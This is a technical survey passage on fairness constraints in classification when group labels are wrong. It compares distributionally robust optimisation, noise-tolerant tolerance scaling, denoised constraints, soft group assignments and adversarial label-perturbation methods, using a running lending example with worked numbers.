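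- The lender approves no more than α of all applicants. A group with no approvals at all is then still within α of the overall rate.
- The lender approves everyone, so there are no refused applicants for the adversary to bring in.

Under an upper limit, if γ̄ exceeds α, only a classifier that refuses everyone or approves at least 1 − α of all applicants satisfies the constraint. If a lender imposes both limits, each group's γ_j must be no larger than α, unless the lender approves at most α or at least 1 − α of all applicants. If γ̄ exceeds α and α is below one half, only the two trivial classifiers satisfy both limits.

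For true positive rates, the constraint always holds if the overall true positive rate is no higher than α. It also always holds if the lender approves every applicant who would repay, because there are then no refused repayers to assign to a group. A perfect classifier therefore satisfies the constraint under any group labels.

Even when the lender meets the limit, a useful classifier exists only if the features let the lender reach the required rate in every recorded group at once. If the lender only just meets the limit, each group's rate must exactly equal its required rate.

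### Training against the adversary

Wang and colleagues don't use these closed forms to train. They solve the problem numerically, with a method that works for any h.

For data on n people, a candidate distribution for group j is a list of n weights, where w_ji is the weight of person i. At the start, the recorded members of the group have equal weights and everyone else has zero. In the example, each of the 200 recorded members of group B has a weight of 0.005. The adversary may also give weight to the other 800 applicants, which allows members missing from the record to enter the group.

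The constraints join the loss in a single expression, called the Lagrangian:

L = f(θ) + Σ_j λ_j · Σ_i w_ji · h_i(θ).

Here h_i(θ) is the value of h for person i, and λ_j ≥ 0 is a penalty for violating group j's constraint. The classifier's parameters θ should make L small, while the penalties and the weights should make it large. The algorithm starts from some initial values and repeats these steps:

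1. Move θ a small step in the direction that lowers L most steeply. This step reduces the loss and the violations together, and gives more attention to groups with a high penalty.
2. Change each λ_j in proportion to the average of h under the current weights. The penalty rises while the group violates its constraint and falls once the group satisfies it with room to spare.
3. Raise each weight w_ji in proportion to λ_j times h_i. People with high values of h gain the most.
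4. Project the weights back into the permitted set. The new weights are the nearest ones that add up to 1, with none negative, and whose total absolute change from the starting weights is at most 2γ_j. The factor of 2 appears because the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences.

In the worst case for group B, 0.10 of the total weight moves from approved applicants recorded in group B to refused applicants recorded in either group.

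After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the θ with the lowest loss among those it found that satisfy the robust constraints. It doesn't return the last θ because a method in which two sides are updated in response to each other can circle around a solution without settling. The paper proves convergence for its other method, which models how labels go wrong, but not for this algorithm.

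Choosing the best θ requires some care because the adversary's weights change gradually, so in any given round they may lag behind the classifier and understate the worst case. The closed forms avoid this problem. For approval rates, the lender can subtract γ_j from each recorded rate and compare the result with r − α.

Training is also difficult because an approval is either 0 or 1, so a small change in θ usually changes no decision and gives the algorithm no direction in which to adjust θ. The usual remedy is to replace the decision in h with a smooth function of the classifier's score during training. But h then takes many values, and the adversary moves its weight to the applicants with the most extreme scores. If the smooth function can go below 0 or above 1, the constraint used in training may be stricter than the real one.

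### Other uncertainty sets

Total variation is a natural choice for wrong labels because an error rate translates directly into a distance. Other common measures lack this property.

A modest miss rate puts no limit on the chi-square divergence between a group's true and recorded distributions. For each type of person, this divergence takes the squared difference between the two probabilities and divides it by the probability in the reference distribution, here the recorded one, then adds up the results. Suppose self-employed people make up 10% of the true group but only 0.1% of the recorded group, because the records miss nearly all of them. The gap adds about 0.1 to the sum of absolute differences, but 0.099² / 0.001, or about 9.8, to the chi-square divergence. If the recorded group contained no self-employed people at all, the divergence would be infinite.

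Under a chi-square bound, the amount by which the adversary can lower an approval rate also depends on the rate itself. With a radius of ρ, the adversary can lower an approval rate a by √(ρ · a · (1 − a)), as long as the result isn't negative. A radius of 0.042 lets it lower a rate of 60% by 10 points but a rate of 95% by only about 4.5. A total variation bound of 0.10 lets it lower either rate by 10 points.

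A large uncertainty set can also make the guarantee meaningless. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) shows this for changes in the mix of groups after training, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of the difference between distributions. If a group makes up 20% of the training data and the lender wants the guarantee to hold for any share from 10% to 90%, the set needs a radius of at least 1.15. A set that large also includes distributions made up of any 32% of the population alone, so a classifier that is wrong about 32% of people has a worst-case error rate of 100%.

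Taturyan and colleagues avoid this by letting only the groups' shares vary and keeping the features and outcomes within each group fixed. Their approach is far less cautious, but it assumes that the group labels are right.

Much of the work on robust fairness constraints assumes that the recorded group labels are correct. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, require a fairness gap to stay within a tolerance for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. Changing an applicant's income from $30,000 to $31,000 adds little to the distance, and changing it to $90,000 adds much more. Ehyaei and colleagues set the distance for any change in group or outcome to infinity, which they describe as "absolute trust" in those values, so only the features can vary.

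This adversary changes applicants near the boundary between approval and refusal. Suppose the lender approves everyone above a certain income, and the ball allows an average change of $20 across 1,000 applicants, or $20,000 in total. If 40 approved members of group B earn $500 more than the threshold, the adversary can push them all below it, which lowers the approval rate of a group of 200 by 20 points. If the nearest approved members earn $5,000 more than the threshold, it can push only four below. Under a total variation bound, their incomes would make no difference, because the adversary may replace any applicant with any other.

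Ehyaei and colleagues calculate the worst case using a dual problem, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single penalty λ on movement. For a given λ, each applicant moves to the point where the gain in unfairness minus the penalty for moving is largest. The best λ balances these gains against the size of the ball.

They also prove that, for any tolerance, some non-constant classifier will almost surely satisfy the robust constraint. The limits above show that total variation offers no such guarantee. But this guarantee is weak, because a classifier counts as non-constant even if it gives everyone in the data the same answer and differs only for applicants unlike any of them.

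Their method also addresses sampling variation, which correct labels wouldn't remove. When they repeatedly drew 1,000 records and retrained a model, the measured fairness gaps varied widely. The guarantee of Wang and colleagues applies to the distribution behind the recorded group, but a lender has only a sample from it. With 200 recorded members and an approval rate of 60%, the standard error of that rate is about 3.5 percentage points. A lender that wants a guarantee for future applicants has to allow for this error in addition to γ.

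### Protecting the worst-off group instead

A lender with no group labels can build one set of distributions around the whole population, rather than one around each recorded group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) does this, assuming only a lower limit, s, on the share of the smallest group. Any group at least that large is the population with some people given more weight and others less, so a large enough set must contain it. Minimising the worst average loss over the set then limits the loss of every group, even though the lender doesn't know who belongs to it.

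Hashimoto and colleagues use a chi-square set with a radius of (1/s − 1)², where s is a lower bound on the smallest group's share of the population. If s is 20%, the radius is 16, which is larger than necessary. Moving from the population to such a group multiplies each person's weight by at most 1/s, so the population average of the squared multiplier is at most 1/s and the divergence is at most 1/s − 1, which is 4. A radius of 16 covers any group that makes up at least 6% of the population, so a classifier that is wrong about 6% of people already has a worst-case error rate of 100%. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose for error rates, because the worst distribution may consist entirely of misclassified people, and they train on smoother losses. In their dual problem, people whose loss is below a threshold contribute nothing, and any excess above it is squared.

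*Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) derives a tighter bound from the fact that a group's average loss can't exceed the average of the *k* largest losses in the data, where *k* is the size of the smallest possible group. With 1,000 people and a minimum share of 20%, that is the average of the 200 largest losses.

Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly concerned with services that people can leave. If a speech recogniser works badly for a minority, some of them stop using it, the next training set contains fewer of them, and the recogniser gets even worse for those who remain. In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training became unstable and accuracy for the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. DRO kept it at about 80%.

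They also built text autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets and had 1,000 people try them. When they used the answers to simulate which users would stay, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention both fell slightly for the majority.

Even with a low loss in every group, though, a lender can have unequal approval rates and true positive rates. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each would repay. The lender approves all 50 repayers and 10 defaulters in the first group, and 40 repayers and no defaulters in the second. Both groups have an error rate of 10%, but the approval rates are 60% and 40%, and the true positive rates are 100% and 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that their method can't enforce fairness as a constraint and call it "unsuitable" for decisions about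 loans, criminality or admissions. They add that noisy data weaken the bound, because a few corrupted records with high losses can look like a minority group.

When group labels are available, group DRO can target the worst-off group directly by minimising the largest of the groups' average losses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that this method requires group labels for all training and validation examples. In its basic form, it also treats each group's data as accurately representing that group.

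*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) drops the second requirement. It places a Wasserstein ball around each group's observed distribution, much as Wang and colleagues use total variation. The model minimises the loss while one adversary chooses the group weights and another chooses the worst distribution within each group. The algorithm first shifts every training example towards a higher loss, with a penalty for distance. It then gives more weight to groups whose shifted examples have high losses, and finally updates the model. This covers sampling error and change over time, but each example keeps its recorded group.

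Cao and Li (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, allow the outcomes to be corrupted arbitrarily but again treat the group labels as known. They prove that an efficient algorithm can train a single artificial neuron to within a constant factor of the best possible worst-group result.

Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, penalise differences between groups without forbidding them. In one version of their method, the objective for two groups is the average risk plus κ · s_A · s_B times the gap between the groups' risks, where s_A and s_B are the groups' shares and κ is between 0 and 1. With shares of 80% and 20% and κ at its maximum, the gap has a weight of 0.16. If group B has the higher risk, this is the same as raising its weight in training from 20% to 36%. The penalty never makes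 the problem infeasible, which a robust constraint can do, but it also doesn't limit the gap that remains.

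## Modelling how the labels go wrong

DRO describes the label errors in each group by one number, the error bound γ, so it has to allow for every pattern of errors within that bound. A lender often knows more than this. If it has checked a sample of its labels, it can draw up a table showing how often members of each group are recorded as members of each of the other groups.

The table alone makes the worst case somewhat milder. The lender can keep much more of its tolerance if it also assumes that the errors are independent of the classifier's decisions. For example, if 10% of labels flip at random between two equally large groups, a tolerance of 5 percentage points shrinks to 4, whereas DRO would reduce it to −5.

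### Random flips between two groups

Suppose two groups are equally large and each label flips with probability ε, whatever the person's features and whatever the decision. Outsiders then make up a share ε of each recorded group, so the earlier formula for random errors becomes

recorded gap = (1 − 2ε) × true gap.

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) uses this relation to correct the tolerance. A lender that wants a tolerance of α on the true groups enforces (1 − 2ε)α on the recorded groups. In the general case, it multiplies the permitted gap between the two groups by 1 − q_A − q_B, where q_A and q_B are the false-inclusion rates. The lender can then use any fair-training method that accepts a tolerance, without finding out which individual labels are wrong.

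DRO subtracts the error bound from the tolerance instead of scaling it. The table shows both results for two equal groups and an intended tolerance of 5 percentage points on approval rates.

| Labels flipped | Tolerance if flips are random | Tolerance under DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 | 4 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | −5 |
| 20% | 3 | −15 |

The benefit can be even larger when errors run only one way. Suppose 40 of the 200 members of group B hide their membership at random, and nobody from group A claims to be in B. The recorded group B is then a random sample of the true one, so its approval rate is right on average. The recorded group A has 840 people, of whom 40 don't belong, so the recorded gap is about 95% of the true gap. Keeping the true gap within 5 points therefore only requires keeping the recorded gap within about 4.8, even though the 20% miss rate would give group B an error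 bound of 0.20 under DRO.

The simple factor applies to the gap between the groups, but the correction for a tolerance on each group's distance from the overall rate also depends on the groups' sizes. In the running example, group B is 20 points below the overall approval rate, but appears to be only 12.3 points below after 10% of group labels are flipped at random. A tolerance of 5 points therefore has to shrink to 3.1, not the 3.3 that the simple factor gives. Lamy and colleagues prove that halving the tolerance given by the simple factor is always safe, which here would leave 1.7 points.

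Second, comparing groups' true positive rates requires label error rates measured only among people who would repay. In the same example, these error rates add up to about 42%, so a permitted gap of 5 points shrinks to 2.9. Lamy and colleagues show how to calculate them from the ordinary error rates and the groups' base rates, but suggest that estimating them directly is often easier.

With 15% of the race labels flipped in a dataset on reoffending, the scaled tolerance kept the true gap close to the intended limit, while training on the flipped labels without correction produced a gap well above it. Trying to repair individual labels before training reduced accuracy more than scaling the tolerance did. The experiments cover only two groups, and the paper leaves errors that depend on a person's features to future work.

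### Inverting the table of errors

With more than two groups, one factor is no longer enough, because confusing two groups with similar approval rates does less damage than confusing two with very different rates. Celis and colleagues therefore use the whole table. They call it H, and H_ij is the probability that a member of group i appears in the records as a member of group j. If errors don't depend on the decision, then

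approved people recorded in j = Σ_i H_ij × (approved people who truly belong to i).

There is one such equation for each recorded group and one unknown for each true group, so the lender can solve for the unknowns by inverting the matrix. The same calculation gives the true group sizes, and dividing the unknowns by these sizes gives the true approval rates. Celis and colleagues place their fairness constraints on these reconstructed rates and call the constraints "denoised".

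Suppose the lender in the running example has this table:

| | Recorded as A | Recorded as B |
|---|---|---|
| True group A | 95% | 5% |
| True group B | 20% | 80% |

The records show 800 people in group A, of whom the lender approved 590, and 200 people in group B, of whom it approved 110. Writing a and b for the true numbers of approvals,

590 = 0.95a + 0.20b
110 = 0.05a + 0.80b.

The solution is a = 600 and b = 100. The same equations for group sizes give 800 and 200, so the true approval rates are 75% and 50%, compared with recorded rates of 73.75% and 55%.

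The ratio is 0.75 for the recorded rates and 0.67 for the reconstructed rates, so a lender that required a ratio of at least 0.7 would pass on the recorded labels but fail the denoised constraint. Under DRO, the lender would have to plan for a 35% approval rate in group B because the miss rate is 20%.

The method also covers measures whose denominator depends on the classifier, such as the share of a group's approved applicants who default. The lender reconstructs the numerator and the denominator separately. It rests on three main assumptions:

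- The lender knows H, and a person's chance of being mislabelled depends only on the true group.
- The records place more than half of each group's members correctly, which ensures that H has an inverse.
- The best fair classifier approves enough people in every group. For approval rates, the approved members of each group must make up at least a share λ of the population. In the example, the smaller number is 100 out of 1,000, so λ could be at most 0.1.

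The guarantee relies on the last assumption because a rate based on only a few approvals is hard to reconstruct from flipped labels. Celis and colleagues say that a lender can still run the method with λ set to zero, but the guarantee no longer holds.

To allow for sampling error, they relax the required ratio τ by a small amount δ. They prove that with high probability the resulting classifier has no higher loss on the data than the best classifier that is fair to the true groups, and that its true ratio is at least τ − 3δ. For two groups, write d for 1 minus the two flip probabilities, n for the number of records and t for the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex the permitted classifiers are. The chance that an unfair classifier slips through is then at most a constant times

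exp( −d²λ²δ²n / 5000 + t · ln(50 / (dλδ)) ).

This bound is uninformative for datasets of ordinary size. In the example, where d is 0.75 and λ is 0.1, setting δ to 0.05 and t to 1 makes the exponent negative only if the lender has more than three billion records. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than necessary, so the method may work well with much less data, but the evidence for that has to come from tests.

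The denoised program isn't convex, and the implementation uses a general-purpose solver that can stop at a suboptimal solution. The theorem's accuracy guarantee covers only the best classifier that satisfies the denoised constraints, so it doesn't carry over to the implementation. The fairness guarantee still applies because it covers every classifier that satisfies those constraints.

Errors in the table matter most for small groups. If 8% rather than 5% of group A were recorded as B, the same records would imply that group B had about 167 members, 75 of them approved. Its approval rate would be 45% rather than 50%, so an error of three percentage points in one entry changes the estimated rate by five. Celis and colleagues prove that, for two groups and approval rates, the guaranteed ratio falls by at most an amount proportional to the largest error in the table.

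### Soft group assignments

A lender may trust its table but not believe that errors are independent of its decisions. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, study this problem for auditors. The auditor has one dataset with decisions and proxies, such as surname and postcode, and another with the same proxies and the true groups. No dataset links the decisions to the true groups. If the recorded group is the proxy, the auditor is in the lender's position.

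The lender knows that 160 of the 200 people recorded in group B truly belong there and that it approved 110 of the 200, but it doesn't know how many of those 110 truly belong.

| Recorded in group B | True members | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | between 70 and 110 | between 0 and 40 | 110 |
| Refused | between 50 and 90 | between 0 and 40 | 90 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Recorded group B contains 160 true members of B. Only 90 people in that recorded group were refused, so between 70 and 110 of the true members were approved. In recorded group A, 40 of the 800 people truly belong to B, and the lender could have approved all or none of them. Between 70 and 150 of the 200 true members of B were therefore approved, a rate of 35% to 75%. Since the total number of approvals is fixed, the true gap between A and B could be anything from 44 points in favour of A to 6 points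 in favour of B.

Kallus and colleagues express this uncertainty through weights. The weight w(j | ŷ, k) is the probability that a person with decision ŷ and recorded group k truly belongs to group j. This is a soft assignment because each person counts partly towards several groups. The weights must satisfy two kinds of constraint:

- For each true group j and recorded group k, the weights must average to the known share: w(j | approved, k) · P(approved | k) + w(j | refused, k) · P(refused | k) = P(G = j | Ĝ = k). This is the law of total probability.
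- For each kind of person, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the true groups.

At the lowest rate for group B, each refused person recorded in B has weight 1 and each approved person recorded in B has weight 70/110, or 0.64. The average weight is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.64 = 0.80, which matches the table.

For two groups, Kallus and colleagues give closed formulas for the ends of the range and prove that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions. More records of the same kind don't narrow the range, since it remains even if the lender knows every total exactly. Better proxies do narrow it, and it shrinks to a single value if each value of the proxy determines either the person's group or the decision and outcome.

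The method gave wide ranges when applied to 14,903 US mortgage applications, with county, income or both as proxies for race. Every range contained both zero and the true gap, which was known because applicants had reported their race. Assuming that people with similar incomes have similar weights narrowed the ranges only slightly. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the ranges were narrow because genetic data predicted race so well.

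### Training with soft assignments

Wang and colleagues turn this audit into a training method, the second of their two robust approaches. The classifier must satisfy each group's fairness constraint for every set of weights that the table permits:

minimise f(θ) subject to max E[ h(θ, X, Y) · w(j | Ŷ, Y, Ĝ) ] / P(G = j) ≤ 0 for every group j,

where the maximum runs over the permitted weights. The weights now also depend on the outcome Y, so that the method can handle true and false positive rates.

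The lender needs the table that runs in the opposite direction from H, giving the share of people in each recorded group who truly belong to each group. It can estimate these shares from a small sample with both recorded and true labels, without features or outcomes. The recorded and true groups don't have to be the same categories. For example, country of residence could stand in for the language spoken at home.

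Finding the worst case for a fixed classifier is a linear program, because both the fairness constraint and the restrictions on the weights are linear in w. With three true and three recorded groups there are 36 weights, and standard software finds the exact maximum quickly. Training is harder, because the permitted weights depend on how many people the classifier approves in each recorded group, so the uncertainty set changes with θ. DRO avoids this because its uncertainty set depends only on the data and γ.

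Wang and colleagues give two algorithms. The ideal one repeats three steps:

1. Hold the penalties λ_j for unfairness fixed, and find the θ that minimises the loss plus the penalised worst-case violations.
2. Calculate each group's worst-case violation by linear programming.
3. Change each penalty in proportion to its group's violation.

The first step contains a second loop. To separate the weights from θ, the algorithm replaces the total-probability constraints with new penalties. In each pass of this loop, it chooses θ and the new penalties together, then moves the weights in the direction that increases the violation.

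The paper proves that, after T rounds, the excess loss and the remaining violation are both at most proportional to 1/T^¼, apart from small errors in the individual steps. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds. The proof assumes an oracle, a subroutine that always finds the best θ and penalties even though the problem isn't convex. No efficient subroutine like this exists in general.

The output is also a collection of classifiers from which the lender picks at random, and the guarantee holds only on average over that choice. Celis and colleagues object that such a mixture can satisfy a fairness requirement on average even when none of its members is both fair and accurate. For example, one classifier might violate a constraint by 10 points while another satisfies it with 10 points to spare.

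The practical algorithm replaces the first step with two that take less computation. It finds the worst weights for the current θ by linear programming, then moves θ a small step as if those weights were fixed. It then updates the penalties and repeats, finally returning a single θ chosen as in the DRO algorithm. Wang and colleagues used this version in their experiments. It has no convergence proof, partly because the step on θ ignores how the permitted weights will change.

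The missing proof matters less for fairness than for accuracy. The lender can check any finished classifier by solving the linear program once for each constraint. A classifier that passes satisfies the robust constraints on that data, however the algorithm found it. But the lender can't know whether a more accurate classifier would also have passed or, if the algorithm finds none that passes, whether one exists.

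*Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) handles very large numbers of constraints by training a model to predict each constraint's penalty from the constraint's features, instead of storing every penalty separately. Wang and colleagues describe this work as an extension of soft assignments because it can enforce fairness on many possible versions of the true groups at once, all consistent with an assumed pattern of errors.

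### How much milder the worst case is

For approval rates in two equal groups, the table often saves nothing. Let a share ε of each recorded group belong to the other group, and write r̂_A and r̂_B for the recorded approval rates. The closed formula of Kallus and colleagues then gives

lowest rate of B = max(0, r̂_B − ε) + max(0, r̂_A − (1 − ε)).

The first term counts true members of B who are recorded in B, and the second counts those recorded in A. As long as the lender refuses at least a share ε of the recorded group A, all the missing members of B could be among those refused, which would make the second term zero. The result would then be r̂_B − ε, the same as under DRO, because the table doesn't determine which people are mislabelled.

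The next table sets ε at 10% and adds the rate that group B would have if the errors were random flips.

| Recorded rate of A | Recorded rate of B | Lowest rate of B, DRO | Lowest rate of B, soft assignments | Rate of B if flips are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 58.8% |
| 95% | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55.6% |
| 95% | 85% | 75% | 80% | 83.8% |

Soft assignments help when few applicants are refused. DRO's adversary can give one refused applicant as much weight as several people, but a soft assignment counts each person at most once. In the earlier example of a lender that refused 10 of 1,000 applicants, DRO gave group B a worst rate of 90%, while soft assignments give the correct limit of 95%.

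This difference matters more for true positive rates, because an accurate classifier refuses few people who would repay. In the earlier example of a recorded group of 400 people, DRO's adversary lowered the true positive rate from 90% to 70% by replacing 20 of the 90 approved repayers with refused ones. Suppose one other recorded group has the same numbers, and 5% of each recorded group actually belongs to the other. With soft assignments, the worst case still removes 20 approved repayers but can add only the other group's 10 refused ones, which leaves 70 approved repayers out of 90, or 78%.

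With three or more groups, the table also restricts where the missing members can be. Suppose the records always identify group A correctly but confuse B and C, which have 200 members each. A fifth of each group is recorded as the other, and the recorded approval rates are 67% for B and 88% for C. Under DRO, B's true approval rate could be as low as 47%, because the adversary can bring in refused applicants from group A. Soft assignments allow the adversary to bring in only people recorded in C, where the lender refused 24 people, so the lowest possible rate is 55%. If the errors were random, the rate would be 60%.

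Independence narrows the range more than any of these assumptions, because it leaves only a single value. In the example with 5% and 20% flips, group B's approval rate could be from 35% to 75% under soft assignments, but it is exactly 50% if the errors are random.

"Independence" can mean two things, which lead to different answers. Lamy and colleagues and Celis and colleagues assume that, among people with the same true group, errors are unrelated to decisions. Kallus and colleagues discuss the assumption that, among people with the same proxy (here, the recorded group), the true group is unrelated to decisions and outcomes. Under the second assumption, the 160 true members of B recorded in B in the example have that recorded group's approval rate of 55%, and the 40 recorded in A have a rate of 73.75%. Group B's rate is then 58.75%, and the gap is 14 points instead of 25.

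The recorded gap is 18.75 points, so one assumption makes the true gap larger than that and the other makes it smaller. The first fits data in which people randomise their own labels, and the second fits a classifier that uses only the proxies. Kallus and colleagues consider the second too unrealistic for most audits, because a surname and an address rarely capture the whole connection between a person's group and the decision.

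## Letting an adversary choose which labels are wrong

Correcting labels with a table of error rates works well when the errors within each group are random. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, assume instead that an adversary chooses which labels are wrong and that the lender knows only η, the overall fraction of wrong labels. Their training method produces a classifier whose error rate is at most 2η above that of the best fair classifier.

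The fairness guarantee is much weaker when an adversary chooses which labels are wrong. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of applicants, the best fair classifier approves half of them, and 1% of labels may be wrong. A lender that wants a ratio of at least 0.8 between the groups' approval rates is then guaranteed a ratio of only 0.32.

### The adversary

The data start as N correct records sampled at random from the population. The adversary sees all of them and knows the population's true distribution and the lender's training algorithm. It chooses up to ηN records and changes their group labels in any way, but does not change their features or outcomes. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi call this the η-Hamming model.

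The adversarial model is meant to cover several real cases. People may misreport their group strategically, or someone may tamper with the records. Software that fills in missing labels can make the same mistake about many similar people, and an unnoticeable change to a photograph can alter the software's guess. A lender can't always estimate such errors from a separate sample.

Even a correct table of error rates can mislead the lender if the adversary chooses whom to mislabel. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi show this for the denoised constraints and for Lamy and colleagues' scaled tolerance. Their example has 1,000 applicants and a required ratio of 0.8.

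| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 250 | 200 |
| Recorded in the group | 450 | 550 |
| Recorded in the group and would repay | 250 | 200 |

A perfect classifier approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of exactly 0.8. The adversary relabels 50 defaulters from group A as B. The lender correctly believes that 10% of group A is recorded as B, but the denoised method assumes that these people have group A's average approval rate. It therefore estimates approval rates of 55.6% and 34.4%, a ratio of 0.62, and rejects the perfect classifier. If the features show only whether someone would repay, every other classifier that gives identical applicants the same answer has an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher.

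### Keeping the fairness ratio stable

The lender can't simply enforce the ratio on the recorded groups either. Suppose it approves 50 of the 800 people in group A and none of the 200 in group B, so the true ratio is zero. If the adversary relabels 10 of the approved people as members of B, only 1% of all labels are wrong, but the recorded approval rates become 5.1% for A and 4.8% for B, a ratio of 0.94.

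The adversary succeeds here because there are so few approvals. The method therefore requires a minimum number of approvals in every group. Like the denoised method, it assumes that the best fair classifier's approvals in each group make up at least a known share λ of all applicants. λ is smaller for true positive rates because only approved repayers count.

This minimum limits how far the adversary can move the ratio. A group's approval rate is its approved members' share of all applicants divided by the whole group's share. Changing a fraction η of the labels shifts each share by at most η. Both shares are at least λ, so each changes by at most a proportion η/λ. In the worst case one falls and the other rises, which multiplies the rate by (1 − η/λ)/(1 + η/λ). The ratio compares two such rates, so the factor for the ratio is

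((1 − η/λ) / (1 + η/λ))².

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi call a classifier stable if the adversary can't change its ratio by more than a given factor. Apart from a small allowance for sampling error, their "error-tolerant program" minimises the error on the recorded data under two constraints:

- The recorded ratio is at least τ times the factor above, where τ is the ratio the lender wants for the true groups.
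- The approved members of every recorded group make up at least λ − η of all records.

The constraint on the ratio is looser than the lender's real requirement, whereas DRO makes the requirement stricter. It has to be looser because the adversary can make the best fair classifier look less fair than it is. That classifier has a true ratio of at least τ, so its recorded ratio is at least τ times the factor. Its true approved share in each group is at least λ, so its recorded share is at least λ − η. It therefore always satisfies both constraints, and the program's classifier can't be much less accurate.

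The lender doesn't know the best fair classifier, so it has to choose λ from context. A lower λ weakens the fairness guarantee, but if λ is too high, the program may exclude that classifier, and then the accuracy guarantee fails. Like the denoised program, this one isn't convex, but Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi show that solving a series of convex problems gives the best accuracy with an arbitrarily small extra violation of fairness.

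### What the program guarantees

The program's classifier is guaranteed a true error at most 2η above that of the best fair classifier. Wrong labels affect at most a share η of records, so they change any classifier's measured error by at most η. The program's classifier has a measured error no higher than the best fair classifier's, and each of these two measurements can be off by up to η.

This loss arises only if the classifier uses the group label to make decisions. A classifier that ignores the label makes the same decisions however the adversary changes it, so the argument then gives no loss beyond sampling error.

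The stability factor applies twice to fairness, once because the program loosens the required ratio and again because the true ratio may be lower than the recorded one. The second time, the factor uses λ − 2η in place of λ, because a true group's approved members may make up only λ − 2η of the population. The simplified bound in the theorem is a shortfall of at most 8ητ/(λ − 2η), provided that η is less than λ/2. The table multiplies the exact factors, which gives a slightly better guarantee. It uses the opening example, where the required ratio is 0.8 and λ is 0.1 (half of a group of 20%).

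| Labels that may be wrong | Ratio required on the recorded groups | Ratio guaranteed for the true groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 0.5% | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2% | 0.36 | 0.09 |

At 5% there is no guarantee at all.

A lender can get a stronger guarantee if it can estimate each group's size and how many members the best fair classifier would approve. A second version of the program then uses these estimates to calculate the most damaging way to divide the errors between groups. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of applicants, the best fair classifier approves half of each, the lender's classifiers ignore the group label, and 1% of labels are wrong, the second version raises the required recorded ratio from 0.54 to 0.75 and the guaranteed true ratio from 0.32 to 0.45.

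The lender can also check the classifier after training. Suppose it approves 400 of the 800 people recorded in group A and 80 of the 200 recorded in B, and at most 10 labels are wrong. The worst case is that 10 approved people recorded in B belong to A. The true approval rates are then 410 out of 810 and 70 out of 190, a ratio of 0.73. The guarantee of 0.32 is much lower because it has to cover every classifier the program might return, including those that only just meet the loosened constraint.

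The method handles more than two groups and several fairness requirements at once. The same guarantees hold even if the adversary can change the features and outcomes of the records it picks.

### What no method can guarantee

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove three limits on what any training method can guarantee for the ratio of approval rates. In each proof, they describe several populations that need different classifiers and show that the adversary can make the populations' records look alike, so any classifier the lender chooses fails in at least one of them. They assume that the lender can treat the same kind of applicant differently in different groups, so the proofs don't cover lenders that ignore the group label when making decisions.

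If there is no minimum λ and τ is above one half, even a tiny η prevents any method from guaranteeing both a true ratio above one half and an error rate less than 50 percentage points above the best. The proof uses a group so small that the adversary can rewrite its whole membership. Applicants of kind P repay, while those of kinds Q and R default. The large group is about half P and half Q, so an accurate classifier approves about half of it. The tiny group is an even mix of two kinds, but the lender can't tell which two.

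- If the lender approves at least two kinds in the tiny group, it may be approving everyone there, and the ratio is about one half.
- If it approves at most one kind, it may be refusing everyone there, and the ratio is zero.

Knowing λ helps, but a shortfall of order η/λ is still unavoidable. Suppose λ is at most ¼ and the required ratio is 1. If a method guarantees a shortfall smaller than roughly (1 − 4λ) · η/(10λ), its error rate in some population exceeds the best by at least ¼ − 2η/5. The proof reuses the earlier argument with three rare kinds of applicant. These applicants are a small part of the smaller group, so approving too many or too few of them shifts that group's approval rate only slightly.

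The theorem leaves room for a much stronger guarantee than the program's. With η at 1% and λ at 0.1, the theorem rules out only shortfalls below about 0.006, while the program's guarantee allows one of about 0.6. A better method, or a better proof for the same method, could make the guarantee much more useful.

Third, no method can guarantee an error rate less than η above the best, even if it gives up almost all fairness. The proof uses two populations. In each, two rare kinds of applicants together make up 2η of the population, and whether they repay depends on their group. In one population, the first kind repays if they belong to group A and the second if they belong to group B. In the other, it is the reverse. The adversary flips the group labels of half of these applicants at random, which makes the two sets of records indistinguishable. Any decision about a rare applicant is wrong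 in one of the two populations, so the two error rates add up to at least 2η, and one of them is at least η. The program's loss of 2η is therefore at most twice the minimum.

### Comparison with DRO

The two approaches make opposite choices about what to protect.

| | DRO | Error-tolerant program |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed limit on errors | γ for each group | η for all records together |
| Other assumption | None | Best fair classifier approves enough people in each group |
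| Requirement on the recorded groups | Stricter than for the true groups | Looser than for the true groups |
| Fairness to the true groups | Full requirement met | Shortfall of order η/λ |
| Error compared with the best fair classifier | No guarantee | At most 2η higher |

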